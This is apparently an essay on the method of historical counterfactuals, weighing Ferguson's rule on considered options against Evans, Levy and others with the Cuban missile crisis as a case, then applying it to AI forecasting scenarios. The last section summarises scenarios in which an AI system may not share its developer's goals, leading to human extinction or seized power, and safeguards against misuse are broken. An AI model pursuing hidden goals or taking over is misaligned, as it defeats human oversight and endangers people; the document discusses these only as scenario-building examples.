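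Ferguson mocked Pascal's remark about Cleopatra's nose in 1997, and Evans mocks it too. Evans thinks the Roman Empire would most probably have arisen anyway, perhaps at a slightly different time, because larger forces were at work than one man's infatuation. This answer is consistent with Evans's belief that large forces usually prevail. But Ferguson cannot reject Pascal's example merely because the cause is small if he also believes in the butterfly effect.

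Chaos theory makes it as hard to reason about what follows the antecedent as about what precedes it. If Charles I had beaten the Scots in 1639, thousands of people would have been in different places, and in a chaotic atmosphere even their movements would eventually have altered the weather everywhere. Anyone who accepts the butterfly effect therefore cannot assume that Europe would have had the same weather in June 1944, or that the same individuals would have been born. Yet Ferguson's afterword keeps Margaret Thatcher and Michael Foot in a history that changed course in the 1640s. The afterword is partly a joke, but shorter counterfactuals have the same problem to a lesser degree.

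Weather forecasters deal with chaos by running a model many times from slightly different physical conditions, often varied by amounts too small for anyone to observe, and counting how often it rains. Ferguson's method only slightly resembles this, though he describes counterfactual scenarios in similar language, as "simulations based on calculations about the relative probability of plausible outcomes". He considers only alternatives that people at the time are known to have had in mind.

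He could reconcile the two ideas by treating the rule only as a limit on what historians can show. A storm that nobody foresaw would then be hard to study but not necessarily unlikely.

### One change and then no more

Counterfactual writers can also be determinists about what follows their one change. Evans makes this criticism of a much older book than Ferguson's. In 1836 Louis Geoffroy, an adopted son of Napoleon, published a history in which the emperor marches north from Moscow to St Petersburg, defeats the Russians, and goes on to conquer England, Asia and finally the world. Evans remarks that in Geoffroy's account a single change at Moscow leads to an enormous chain of events, with no possibility that anything might deviate or go into reverse.

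A diagram by the philosopher Charles Renouvier, who published an alternative history in 1857, clearly shows the fault of allowing alternatives to the real past but not to the invented one. In Evans's description, short dead-end branches keep splitting off from real history, while the imaginary history is a single unbroken line.

Several reviewers have found something similar in recent work. The Irish Times' *A strange sense of history* reports Evans's view that counterfactual writers trace the effects of one small change but ignore the countless later chances that could have diverted events. This is the reviewer's paraphrase, but it matches Evans's comments on Geoffroy and his complaint, quoted by Sunstein, that long-range speculations "elide too many links". A review of *Virtual History* in The Spectator (1997) had already criticized the chapter on Kennedy for "iron determinism" because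 it stated flatly that he would "never" have taken the political risks that Johnson took over civil rights. The reviewer added that even E. H. Carr would not have gone so far.

A historian can conclude that Kennedy's survival would have changed little without being a determinist. The political scientist Benjamin Mueller, writing in the forum by Elman and colleagues, notes that a counterfactual favours determinism if changing the past leads to the same result, and contingency if a tiny change has huge effects. The word "never" does deserve criticism. Riots might have frightened Kennedy into acting, or his brother might have persuaded him, and a careful historian would say how likely that was.

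Ferguson's rule does not require anyone to write like this, but applying it throughout a counterfactual would make the fault unavoidable. If Kennedy had lived, he and his advisers would have considered many options after November 1963, but there are no records of those discussions because they never took place. A historian limited to recorded options would run out of alternatives soon after the change and have to follow a single line, as Renouvier did. This is another reason to limit the rule to the antecedent and judge the consequent by other means.

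### Ideas that people might have had

Ferguson's rule might be deterministic in a third way, because it treats the list of options that contemporaries considered as fixed. People's ideas have causes too, and with a different adviser, a different book or a longer meeting, they might have thought of something else. Someone who treats the list as fixed is a determinist about ideas, even while insisting that people were free to choose among the ones they had.

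Ragusa's quarantine of 1377 illustrates the difficulty. If nobody there had suggested isolating travellers in 1376, the rule would make an earlier quarantine implausible until the moment somebody thought of it. Yet the officials who thought of it in 1377 knew little more than they had a year before and had much the same powers, so they could presumably have thought of it sooner. This version of the charge concerns the rule itself, not just how historians use it. It is especially uncomfortable for Ferguson, who follows Collingwood in treating history as the history of thought, because such a history would seem to include ideas that people narrowly failed to have.

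The best answer is that ideas are much harder to vary responsibly than troop movements. Almost any idea seems obvious in hindsight, and a historian who is free to give contemporaries new thoughts can soon have them thinking like modern people. Ferguson's rule also becomes less rigid if the thoughts of any contemporary count, since a king who never had an idea himself could have picked it up from a physician or a pamphlet.

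Both points have some force, but they support requiring only that contemporaries could have had an idea, not that somebody actually had it. To judge whether they could have, a historian would look at what people knew, whom they talked to and whether others in similar circumstances had the same thought. What people actually considered should stay fixed when the aim is to explain why they acted as they did. In *The Coming of the Third Reich*, Evans asks readers to remember that people in 1930 could not know what 1933 would bring, and adds that with such knowledge they would doubtless have chosen differently. His second remark is a counterfactual about what people knew, and it is useful because nobody in 1930 could have had that knowledge.

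### Evans's own counterfactuals

Evans does not deny that causal claims imply counterfactuals. According to Nolan, he holds in the earlier essay and in his reply to its critics that these counterfactuals are "downstream", meaning that historians must establish what caused an event before they are entitled to say what would have happened without the cause. This may explain why Evans shows so little interest in how historians should choose antecedents. If counterfactuals only restate conclusions that historians have already reached, the choice of antecedent hardly matters.

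Nolan doubts that historians reason in such tidy stages. He cites the historian Jeremy Black, who finds that considering counterfactuals helps him reach causal conclusions. He also argues that people would have little use for "if" sentences about the past if they never reasoned from them to causes. He admits that neither argument is likely to persuade anyone who has already taken a side. He agrees with Evans that long, detailed alternative histories are marginal to good historical work, and mainly defends shorter, vaguer ones.

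Sunstein argues that Evans relies on counterfactuals even when attacking them. Evans disputes Ferguson's claim about 1914, saying there is no evidence that Germany would have wanted less if Britain had stayed out. He thinks Germany would probably have declared war on Britain anyway, with a much better chance of winning, which is itself a claim about a war that never happened. Evans also explains the fashion for counterfactuals by the decline of the great ideologies and the rise of postmodernism, which implies that the fashion would have been weaker without those changes. When Evans says that historians prefer the word "probably", Sunstein replies that Evans would surely not drop his objections if Ferguson had added it.

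Ferguson makes the same point more rudely in 2017, calling Evans a "closet counterfactualist". His best evidence is Evans's discussion of the plot to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944. Evans thinks that if the bomb had killed Hitler, there would probably have been a civil war and surely a power struggle among leading Nazis, and the regime could not have lasted much longer. Even the dedication of *Altered Pasts*, to "Christine", is an unfinished counterfactual about their never having met.

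Ferguson is less fair when he says that Evans believes large events must have equally large causes. In the passage he quotes, Evans allows that chance events had major effects but insists that larger factors also had to be at work. Someone who says that a dropped match can burn down a forest in a dry summer but do nothing in a wet one is not claiming that a large fire must have an equally large cause. Ferguson has a better case against Evans's remark that historians like to "pile up causes until events are overdetermined", so that an event would still have happened if one of its causes had failed. Some events may be like this, but a historian who assumes it of wars and revolutions in general has decided in advance that no small change could have prevented them. Showing that an event was overdetermined also requires further counterfactuals, because the historian has to ask what would have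 happened if each cause had been missing.

Rosenfeld gave Evans more credit. He thought that *Altered Pasts* made many valid points about weak work in the field but neglected the evidence on the other side. In The Counterfactual History Review's *Really?* (2014), he answered a newspaper article in which Evans had accused counterfactual writers of inventing unconstrained actors and reviving a history of kings and battles. Rosenfeld replied that a decent counterfactual balances the freedom of individuals against the structures that limit them. That standard is reasonable, but Ferguson's rule cannot enforce it, because a record that a minister considered an option does not show which structures stood in the way.

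Sunstein suggests different limits. He would dismiss counterfactuals that get the history wrong, those that need wildly elaborate causal chains, and those that change so much that "all bets are off", such as one that gives Nazi Germany mobile phones. None of these tests depends on whether anyone considered the alternative, so a counterfactual in which Hitler dies in a car accident could pass them all. Sunstein's own example of a worthwhile question would satisfy Ferguson too. He asks what would have happened if President Obama had followed the advice, reportedly given by his vice president and his chief of staff, not to push ahead with his health care law in 2010.

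Evans comes nearest to Ferguson's way of thinking when he discusses 1940. John Charmley had argued that a compromise peace with Germany would have saved the British Empire. Churchill had warned his war cabinet that Britain might become "a slave state", and Evans calls this view "a better basis for counterfactual speculation". Ferguson uses contemporaries' views to decide which alternatives a historian may consider, while Evans uses Churchill's here to judge where an alternative would have led. Churchill knew more about Britain's position than most people, but he was also trying to persuade his colleagues to fight on, and he had not seen the German records later available to historians. His warning is good evidence that the cabinet took a compromise peace seriously, but much weaker evidence of what Hitler would have done after one.

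## Must an option have been considered, and must a record survive? The debate since 2005

Evans said little about how historians should choose an antecedent, but Levy made it one of his main concerns. In a 2008 handbook chapter and his 2015 article, Levy came to disagree with Ferguson on two points. He thought historians could sometimes use an option that no contemporary had considered, and that they need not insist on a surviving written record. Ferguson replied in 2017, but only about the records.

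### Options that leaders failed to see

Levy cares about what leaders considered because it can help show that a counterfactual changes little. If a cabinet chose war by eleven votes to ten, a historian who imagines peace has to change only one minister's mind. Levy argues that the closer leaders came to making another choice, the less of history the counterfactual has to rewrite. Their deliberations are therefore evidence that they could easily have chosen differently, but a historian might find such evidence elsewhere. Ferguson, by contrast, requires that contemporaries considered the option.

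Some scholars are stricter than Ferguson. Levy cites the political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, who accept only options that were "available, considered, and narrowly defeated". This would exclude Hess's hopes of an Anglo-German pact, which Ferguson's rule allows if consideration is enough. But the margin of defeat is an imperfect sign of how easily things could have gone otherwise, since a proposal might lose by nine votes to one because its most persuasive supporter was ill that morning.

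Levy also quotes the historian Paul Schroeder, who agreed that historians should study the alternatives contemporaries considered, but thought they should also study those that contemporaries "failed to see at all or to consider seriously". Schroeder wanted historians to ask what else the people involved could have done in the circumstances, and what would probably have resulted.

Schroeder thought the First World War was unavoidable, and he needed to follow his own advice to show it. He argued that the changes required to prevent the war were too many and too difficult. If he had checked only the ways to avoid war that ministers discussed in 1914, a critic could reply that the ministers had missed one. Anyone who claims that an outcome was inevitable has to rule out the overlooked alternatives too, so Ferguson's rule would make inevitability too easy to prove.

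Historians may fill a longer list with options they thought of themselves. To guard against this, Levy requires them to explain why leaders neglected an option. Restoring it is a small change if, for example, a message went astray in an office that normally worked well, or an erratic leader refused for no clear reason to think about the matter. It is not a small change if leaders ignored the option because they believed that the state lacked the resources, that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits or that voters would punish them.

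This is a better test than Ferguson's. It lets historians use an idea that people narrowly failed to have, such as an earlier quarantine at Ragusa, if they can explain what prevented it. It also excludes some options that contemporaries knew well. Ludendorff's larger army, for example, fails the test because German politics stood in the way. The test's practical weakness is that people do not record why an idea did not occur to them, so historians usually have to infer the reason from how the office worked and what its members believed.

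Levy makes a related point with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose a government is considering whether to attack a neighbour. It prefers peace to war and knows the neighbour would fight back, so it decides not to attack. Game theorists call the attack "off the equilibrium path", meaning that the players would never reach it if each acted on its own interests. Ferguson's rule would accept the attack as an antecedent because the government considered it. Levy would not call it a minimal rewrite, because the government would have to want something different or misjudge its neighbour.

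Many games have more than one equilibrium, which is a set of choices that nobody can improve on by changing course alone. Imagine two governments that each score 3 if both hold back and 2 if both mobilise. If only one mobilises, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Each government does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back (3 against 2), and by mobilising if it expects the other to mobilise (2 against 0). Levy accepts a change from one equilibrium to another as minimal, on the ground that it leaves no player worse off. But in this example, a change from peace to mobilisation lowers each government's score by a point. A better reason is that only each side's expectations of the other have to change, not anyone's aims or resources.

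Ferguson addresses none of this in his reply in the 2017 forum by Elman and colleagues. He attributes to Levy the sentence that only alternatives contemporaries actually considered should count as plausible, but Levy was quoting Ferguson's own *Virtual History* before turning to Schroeder's broader view. Ferguson then objects to a footnote in which Levy calls the record requirement too restrictive. He seems to have believed that he and Levy agreed about the rule and differed only over the footnote.

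In his introduction to the forum, Colin Elman points out that Ferguson passes over a "much larger divergence". Levy is willing to call some counterfactuals plausible even though the people involved never considered them. Ferguson also attributes Levy's views to his training as a political scientist, but Elman observes that Levy took the broader view from Schroeder, a historian. The exchange therefore does not answer Schroeder's argument, which is the more serious threat to the rule.

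### Lost records and the séance

Levy objects to the record requirement because some things are never written down and some records are lost. In a passage from the 2008 chapter that Elman quotes, he grants that paper records may be especially compelling evidence of choices not made, but he would not exclude "oral interviews with first-hand observers". He shares Lebow's worry about repressive governments and people who left no archives.

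Ferguson concedes that his requirement excludes some alternatives, including any that people recorded but did not preserve. He asks what else a historian could do: "To guess what other options they contemplated? To hold a séance?" He thinks Levy was wrong to confine the issue to a footnote, because the issue separates historians from political scientists. In his view, political scientists use counterfactuals to explore how politics works, while historians use them to understand the past from the inside.

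For this he relies on Collingwood, whose philosophy of history he sets out in three propositions. The first is that all history is the history of thought. The second is that historians can know a past thought only by re-enacting it, which means thinking it through again. The third is that the re-enacted thought stays enclosed within the historian's present thoughts, so a historian can follow an admiral's plan without believing that the battle is still to come. Collingwood insisted that this requires evidence "existing here and now", so historians can know nothing about a past event that has left no trace today.

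Collingwood's argument is sound, but it shows only that historians need evidence, which Levy never denied. Ferguson needs it to show that the evidence must be a record of somebody discussing the option. Collingwood accepted objects as evidence of thought. By that standard, an army's order for twenty thousand pairs of snow boots is good evidence that somebody considered a winter campaign, even if no surviving paper mentions one. Since Ferguson endorses Collingwood, he presumably accepts such evidence, which makes his requirement less strict than its 1997 wording suggests.

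The séance question also poses no problem for historians who follow Schroeder, though it is a good one to put to a historian who claims to know what a minister was privately thinking. A historian who asks what the minister overlooked isn't trying to read his mind, since there is no past thought to re-enact. A treasury's accounts may be enough evidence to answer the question.

Elman suspects that Ferguson and Levy are closer on records than they realise. Ferguson had allowed "some other form of record" besides paper, and Levy wanted to admit interviews, which are a form of record once someone has taped them or written them up. But Ferguson's rule also asks for "contemporary evidence", and a minister's recollections taped twenty-five years after the event are hardly contemporary. The importance of this difference is clearest in a case where historians have both secret recordings from the time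 and recollections from long afterwards.

### What the tapes of October 1962 contain

In October 1962 American reconnaissance photographs revealed that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October and imposed a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. The United States also rushed some 100,000 troops and more than 500 combat aircraft to Florida, according to *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987).

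On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hinted in a private letter that he would remove the weapons if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly added the condition that the United States remove the fifteen Jupiter missiles it had deployed in Turkey under NATO. Kennedy formally accepted the earlier offer and ignored the later one. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be removed. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the weapons from Cuba.

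Historians have long wanted to know what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had held out in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy might have attacked Cuba, or he might have agreed openly to trade the missiles in Turkey for the ones in Cuba. Lebow calls the crisis "evidence-rich", and the richest evidence is Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings of his crisis committee, ExComm. Welch and Blight say that nobody else in the room knew about the recordings, except possibly his brother. That secrecy makes them about as good a source as a historian could want on which options people considered.

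Both alternatives easily pass Ferguson's rule. *Unsung Mediator*, a study of the role of U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, quotes the tapes of 27 October at length. The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally recommended launching a massive air strike within two days and preparing for an invasion. Kennedy kept returning to the trade. He said any rational man would think it "a very fair trade" and worried about having to bomb and invade Cuba "all because we wouldn't take the missiles out of Turkey".

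But even a record as good as the tapes can miss a lot. Welch and Blight warn that the recordings cover only some of the discussions, because the microphones were in the Cabinet Room, and that parts of them are unintelligible. Most members of ExComm did not know of Robert Kennedy's secret promise to the ambassador, so anyone who had only the committee's discussions would have missed an important part of the settlement.

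Even a recording of the two brothers alone can mislead. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) describes how two American journalists, Holeman and Bartlett, suggested a trade involving the Jupiters to a Soviet contact, Georgi Bolshakov, on 23 October, probably at Robert Kennedy's prompting. That evening Robert told the president about the contacts in a conversation that was also secretly recorded, but he didn't mention the trade. Historians know about it from Bolshakov's reports to Moscow.

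The published accounts were worse, because some of their writers meant to mislead. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes a December 1962 *Saturday Evening Post* article by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, both confidants of the president. They portrayed Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as the only adviser who had wanted to trade American bases for Cuban ones, and quoted an official as saying that "Adlai wanted a Munich". Bartlett himself had floated such a trade about six weeks earlier. Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, also hid the bargain. According to *Unsung Mediator*, Theodore Sorensen, who edited the book after its author's assassination, admitted in 1989 that he had altered the story. The original diary had been "very explicit" that the missiles in Turkey were part of the deal.

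If the thoughts of any contemporary count, even the article is enough to show that the trade satisfies Ferguson's rule, because it reports that Stevenson considered it. Khrushchev's public letter is also enough. On that reading, an open trade was a plausible alternative from 27 October 1962 onwards, and historians did not need secret tapes to establish this. But if the president himself must have considered the option, a historian who trusted the article would have wrongly ruled out the trade.

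Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reached a more discouraging conclusion about the leaders' motives. Lebow reports that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev would share his goals and reasoning with even his closest advisers. He and Stein suspect that Khrushchev himself was never clear about which of his several reasons for sending the missiles mattered most. If so, there was no settled view that a record could have preserved. This is a problem for a method based on re-enacting what people thought. It is less of a problem for a claim that they had a certain option, because an adviser can hear them mention an option without knowing what they wanted from it.

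### Rusk's letter of 1987

In March 1987 a group of historians and former officials met at Hawk's Cay in Florida to discuss the crisis. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state during it, sent them a letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Would Have Made ’62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says*, he disclosed that Kennedy had told him to telephone Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, and dictate a statement for U Thant to make. The statement proposed removing both the Jupiters and the missiles in Cuba. Cordier was to give it to Thant only after a further signal from Rusk, who never sent one because Khrushchev backed down.

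According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the plan would have let Kennedy accept his own proposal as if it were Thant's. George Ball, who had been Rusk's deputy and called himself Rusk's alter ego, had never heard of it. He said everyone at the meeting was astonished, including some of Kennedy's former top advisers. Rusk said only three people had known, and the other two, Kennedy and Cordier, were dead.

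Before 1987, then, a historian who suggested that Kennedy might have arranged for the United Nations to propose the trade could not have met the record requirement. If Ferguson's rule is a test of what could have happened, the idea became plausible only when Rusk's letter arrived. That is as absurd as saying that a fire in an archive could remove an option. Nothing Rusk wrote twenty-five years later could affect what Kennedy, Cordier and Thant were able to do in October 1962.

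The milder reading of the rule, as a limit on what historians may responsibly argue, avoids the absurdity. On this reading, Rusk's letter changed only what historians were entitled to say, though that change was more gradual than the reading suggests. Bernstein's 1980 article *Cuban Missile Crisis* had already drawn on newly declassified minutes and cables to show that Kennedy was more flexible in private than either his admirers or his critics had said. Bernstein knew about the hedged promise to withdraw the Jupiters, but still thought the documents left open what Kennedy would have done next. A historian writing in 1986 could therefore have made a respectable case that Kennedy would have traded openly rather than invade. Rusk's letter strengthened that case and showed a way the trade could have happened.

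The letter did not make the case certain either. The other two men were dead, so nobody could confirm or correct Rusk's memory. When reporters asked Bernstein about the plan in 1987, his answer began, "If it was in fact Kennedy's strategy". Rusk himself had remarked in *Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk and Thomas Schoenbaum* (1985) that the sixteen members of ExComm would write sixteen different accounts of the crisis. Yet both *Unsung Mediator* and the National Security Archive later related the plan as fact.

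Even if Rusk remembered perfectly, he showed only that Kennedy had prepared the option. He told reporters that the trade was one of several possibilities, including a tighter blockade, and that Kennedy would not necessarily have turned to the trade at once. *Unsung Mediator* treats the plan as a sign of how far Kennedy was prepared to go to avoid war. The plan is good evidence that he wanted a way out, but he could have prepared it while hoping never to use it.

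A missing record is stronger evidence that an option was not considered when a considered option was likely to leave one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a historian thinks it equally likely that a leader did or did not consider an option, and then finds no record of it. If the government kept such full minutes that a considered option had a 90 per cent chance of leaving a record, the probability that the leader considered it falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If only three people would have known and the chance of a record was 20 per cent, the probability falls only to about 44 per cent (0.40 ÷ 0.90). Ferguson's requirement that a record survive treats both cases alike, although a historian who knows how an office kept its papers can tell them apart.

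### Potential outcomes and past futures

Gelman found a different merit in Ferguson's rule. In *Potential outcomes, causal inference, and virtual history*, he called it a "potentially rigorous extension" of the way statisticians think about causes, known as the Rubin model after Donald Rubin. In a drug trial, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. The drug's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient, so they compare groups of patients.

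A historian of October 1962 might similarly write Y(trade), Y(air strike) and Y(blockade) for what would have followed each of Kennedy's options. Only one of these outcomes happened, and the historian has no group of comparable cases from which to estimate the others. Gelman liked that Ferguson sent historians to the archives to find out which options belong on the list. In a later post, *More on Pearl’s and Rubin’s frameworks for causal inference*, he explains that he sometimes speaks of potential outcomes instead of counterfactuals because the notation also works before an experiment, when any of the outcomes might still occur. This is very close to Ferguson's remark that the past was once the future.

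The comparison supports Ferguson less than it first appears to. In a drug trial the researchers decide what the alternatives are, and a patient who has never heard of the drug still has a potential outcome with it. So the Rubin model requires a clear list of alternatives, but the people under study need not have thought of them. Ferguson's rule can still give some assurance that an alternative had a chance of happening. Statisticians usually want every patient to have had some chance of receiving each treatment, since otherwise they have nothing to compare. If Kennedy seriously weighed an air strike, there was probably some chance he would order one. His deliberations are therefore useful evidence, as Levy said, but not the only evidence.

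Ferguson's rule works best for historians who want to describe expectations. In *A Past of Possibilities* (2016 in French, 2021 in English), the French historians Quentin Deluermoz and Pierre Singaravélou argue that historians should recover the futures that people once expected, including those that never arrived. For that purpose the rule follows almost by definition, because nobody can have expected a future that nobody imagined.

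Historians of expectations do not have to decide whether the expected future was possible. On 26 October 1962, according to *Unsung Mediator*, most of Kennedy's administration thought a settlement would probably take several weeks of talks in New York. Rusk wanted to give Thant another twenty-four hours before the navy began blocking fuel shipments to Cuba. To explain his advice, a historian has to know what he hoped the talks would achieve. Those hopes are only a small part of the answer to whether the talks could have achieved it.

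### Choosing the change and tracing its effects

The Finnish philosopher Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, thinks that scholars have worried far too much about antecedents. Virmajoki's first objection to Ferguson is that people's opinions are a poor guide to what is possible. At the end of the nineteenth century, few people thought that physics was about to change fundamentally, but it did. A blunter blog version, *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals*, calls Ferguson's criterion "obviously false". The physics example does not support so strong a verdict, because it shows that contemporaries misjudged how likely the change was. Ferguson asks only whether they considered it, and a few physicists may have.

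The second objection is more interesting. Consider the claim "If the barometer had fallen, there would have been a storm." If the barometer fell because the air pressure dropped, a storm may well have followed. If somebody pushed the needle down with a finger, the weather would not have changed. To find out whether the barometer causes storms, one has to imagine the second case. The philosopher James Woodward calls this kind of change an intervention, meaning that it alters the supposed cause and affects the result only through that cause.

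Virmajoki wants historians to imagine their antecedents in the same way, by stipulating the change and asking what follows. If they look for the most plausible way the change could have come about, they may end up studying the effects of something else. In the case of the missile crisis, a historian who wants to know what an open trade would have done to NATO might make the trade more plausible by imagining a more timid president. But a more timid president might have weakened NATO in other ways, and the historian could no longer tell which effects came from the trade.

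On this view, it hardly matters whether anyone considered the antecedent. Virmajoki points to geology, where scientists ask how complex animals would have developed if ice had not covered the Earth hundreds of millions of years ago. Nobody was alive to consider that possibility, and nobody thinks the question improper for that reason. The comparison is fair for questions about causes. A historian can assume an America without railways to measure what they contributed, as Fogel did.

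Virmajoki's proposal removes plausibility from the study of causes but keeps it for Ferguson's other question, whether events could really have gone another way, which is where Ferguson most wanted it. Virmajoki agrees that an outcome is more contingent the more easily it could have been different, and that historians judge this by asking how plausible the alternative conditions were. A historian who claims that the world came close to nuclear war in 1962 must therefore show that Kennedy might have ordered an air strike, not just stipulate one and follow the results. The tapes are excellent evidence for this.

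Virmajoki argues more convincingly that the harder task is tracing what would have followed. This always requires generalisations, some of which are harder to establish than others. Assuming that leaders act consistently, it is fairly easy to show that the United States would not have invaded Cuba if there had been no missiles there, because the administration had already decided that an invasion was not worthwhile. It is much harder to say how physics would have developed if the astronomer Arthur Eddington had not observed starlight bending during the eclipse of 1919, as Einstein had predicted. A historian would need to know how scientists on the two sides of the First World War dealt with each other afterwards, and how much a single observation helps a theory gain acceptance.

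In 2017 Ferguson proposed dropping Levy's requirement that a counterfactual agree with well-established theoretical generalisations, because he knew of no such generalisations in history. Elman replies that Levy also thinks they are scarce, and would often accept modest ones that hold only under certain conditions. Historians need at least these, because a record of what people considered can supply only the start of a counterfactual. Working out what would have followed requires some view of how governments and people usually behave, and Ferguson's proposal offers little help with that.

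The best-known recent example is the claim that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had been president. Nobody doubts that Gore could have won the 2000 election, since, as Levy says, a few ballots in Florida would have changed the result. The political scientist Frank Harvey compared the actual war under George W. Bush with two alternatives, a Gore presidency without the war and one that also went to war. After looking at Gore's beliefs, his probable advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence, he concluded that war under Gore was more likely than peace.

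Ferguson praises Harvey for "playing by the historian's rule", because he used archival records to show that Gore would have received much the same intelligence and advice. But these records are evidence about what would have happened under Gore, and Harvey still had to infer how Gore would have deliberated as president, since no archive contains those deliberations. Benjamin Mueller objects in the same forum that Harvey was far too confident, because leaders can resist the pressures around them. Mueller cites President Obama's decision in August 2013 not to strike Syria, against the expectations of the foreign-policy establishment. One such decision cannot show what Gore would have done, but it is a reason to put the odds of war lower than Harvey's language suggests.

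The missile crisis leads to the same kind of disagreement. Even people who accepted Rusk's story disagreed about how much damage an open trade would have done. James Blight, who organised the 1987 meeting, told the Los Angeles Times that it would have shaken the faith of America's allies, since Kennedy would have seemed to sell out the Turks over a crisis in the Caribbean. Rusk and Ball answered that the Jupiters were obsolete and due to be removed anyway. Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department specialist, said that Turkey and the other NATO governments did not greatly value them.

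On this last point, records from the time support Blight. *Unsung Mediator* quotes an American embassy telegram of 25 October 1962, which reported that Turkey saw the Jupiters as a symbol of the alliance's determination to use atomic weapons against a Russian attack. Two days later the Turkish government sharply rejected Khrushchev's proposal. Turkey would clearly have been angry, but a telegram sent during the crisis cannot settle whether that anger would have done lasting damage to NATO, which depends on how alliances usually recover from such disappointments.

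## How AI scenarios choose which options to include

Kennedy's advisers were making predictions when they argued about an air strike on Cuba. What the strike would have led to is now a counterfactual question only because Kennedy never ordered it. Levy observes that predictions made today later become counterfactuals. Lebow made the same connection when he called rehearsals for the year-2000 computer bug "future counterfactuals". Ferguson's argument for his rule also began from the fact that the past was once the future.

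If the two activities are so alike, should a rule for one apply to the other? A scenario is a concrete, step-by-step account of one way the future might go. Applied to scenarios, Ferguson's rule would limit writers to options that decision-makers are visibly weighing at the time of writing. AI is a good test case because writers have published many detailed scenarios about it and explained how they chose what to include. Their methods depend on whether they want to predict the future, prepare for it or recommend a course of action.

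### Predicting the likeliest path

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published the best-known prediction, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as they race to build AI that can do AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, told Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, that the story was "our best guess at each moment" of what would most likely come next. The scenario therefore includes an option if its authors think somebody would probably take it, even if nobody has discussed it yet.

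This standard applies to only one of the story's two endings. In 2027 OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fifty-fold, but it isn't sure that Agent-4 shares its goals. DeepCent is only two months behind, and OpenBrain can continue or pull back. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the story's authors expected the fatal ending and wrote the other, which he calls a "hail mary pass", to show that things could in theory turn out well.

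A writer who always chooses the most likely continuation leaves out every unlikely event, even when at least one of them will probably happen. If ten independent surprises each have a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next few years, the chance that at least one will happen is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). As Mowshowitz says, a scenario without any unlikely events is itself even more unlikely. The forward rule would make this problem worse, because it would let the writer restore a surprise that officials had discussed and dismissed, but not one that had never occurred to them.

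### Preparing for several futures

Someone who wants to test a policy may learn as much from an unlikely future as from a likely one. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives UK departments five futures to test their policies against. The office says they are "not predictions" and doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

For the first edition in 2023, the office chose five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. It gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which makes 2^5 = 32 combinations. Eliminating the implausible and incoherent ones left thirteen, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition adds the effect of AI on jobs as a sixth factor. The procedure does not require a government to have considered any of the resulting scenarios.

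The office also leaves out every policy response by the UK government. This is almost the reverse of Ferguson's rule, since it excludes the options that British ministers are considering. The exclusion is sensible, because a department that wants to know whether its retraining scheme could cope with mass unemployment needs to imagine a future in which nobody has already solved the problem. But the scenarios include choices by other people. In one, international standards keep AI systems mostly secure, and in another, developers neglect safety because they are competing with each other. The office still had to use research and expert judgement to decide which foreign choices were plausible.

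To build its AI scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 factors and kept nine. Each either happens or doesn't, which gives 2^9 = 512 combinations. The staff discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they rejected a US-China AI arms race in a world where AI cannot yet speed up AI research, because they thought governments would not care enough to race.

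The staff also left out a future they considered plausible, in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, spread without large-scale misuse. They omitted it "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That choice is reasonable for people preparing for trouble, provided that nobody takes the published scenarios as a survey of what is likely. A historian who wanted to know how else events could have gone could not justify dropping an alternative because it was uneventful.

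The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the five resulting scenarios, each with two endings. In "Plateau", a leading company risks its future on an enormous training run. In the first ending, the run brings modest gains and investors lose interest. In the second, it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model openly, and a research collective breaks the safeguards against misuse. Nobody chooses between these endings at the point where they diverge, because the result depends on whether a technique works. A rule about considered options therefore can't be used to choose between them, just as it couldn't be used to settle whether Princip's pistol would jam.

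Exercises come closer to Ferguson's approach, because the participants choose the options themselves. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND, an American research institute, held with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. The organisers supplied the emergency, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants recommended responses, which depended heavily on a few judgements, such as whether restricting AI models would be more useful than pursuing the people misusing them. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

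The exercises produced a record of what informed people would consider in such an emergency, which is the kind of evidence Ferguson wanted. But the participants considered these responses because the organisers had presented them with the accident. If the organisers had been limited to emergencies that officials were already discussing, the exercises might have lost their main benefit.

### Recommending a course: Plan A

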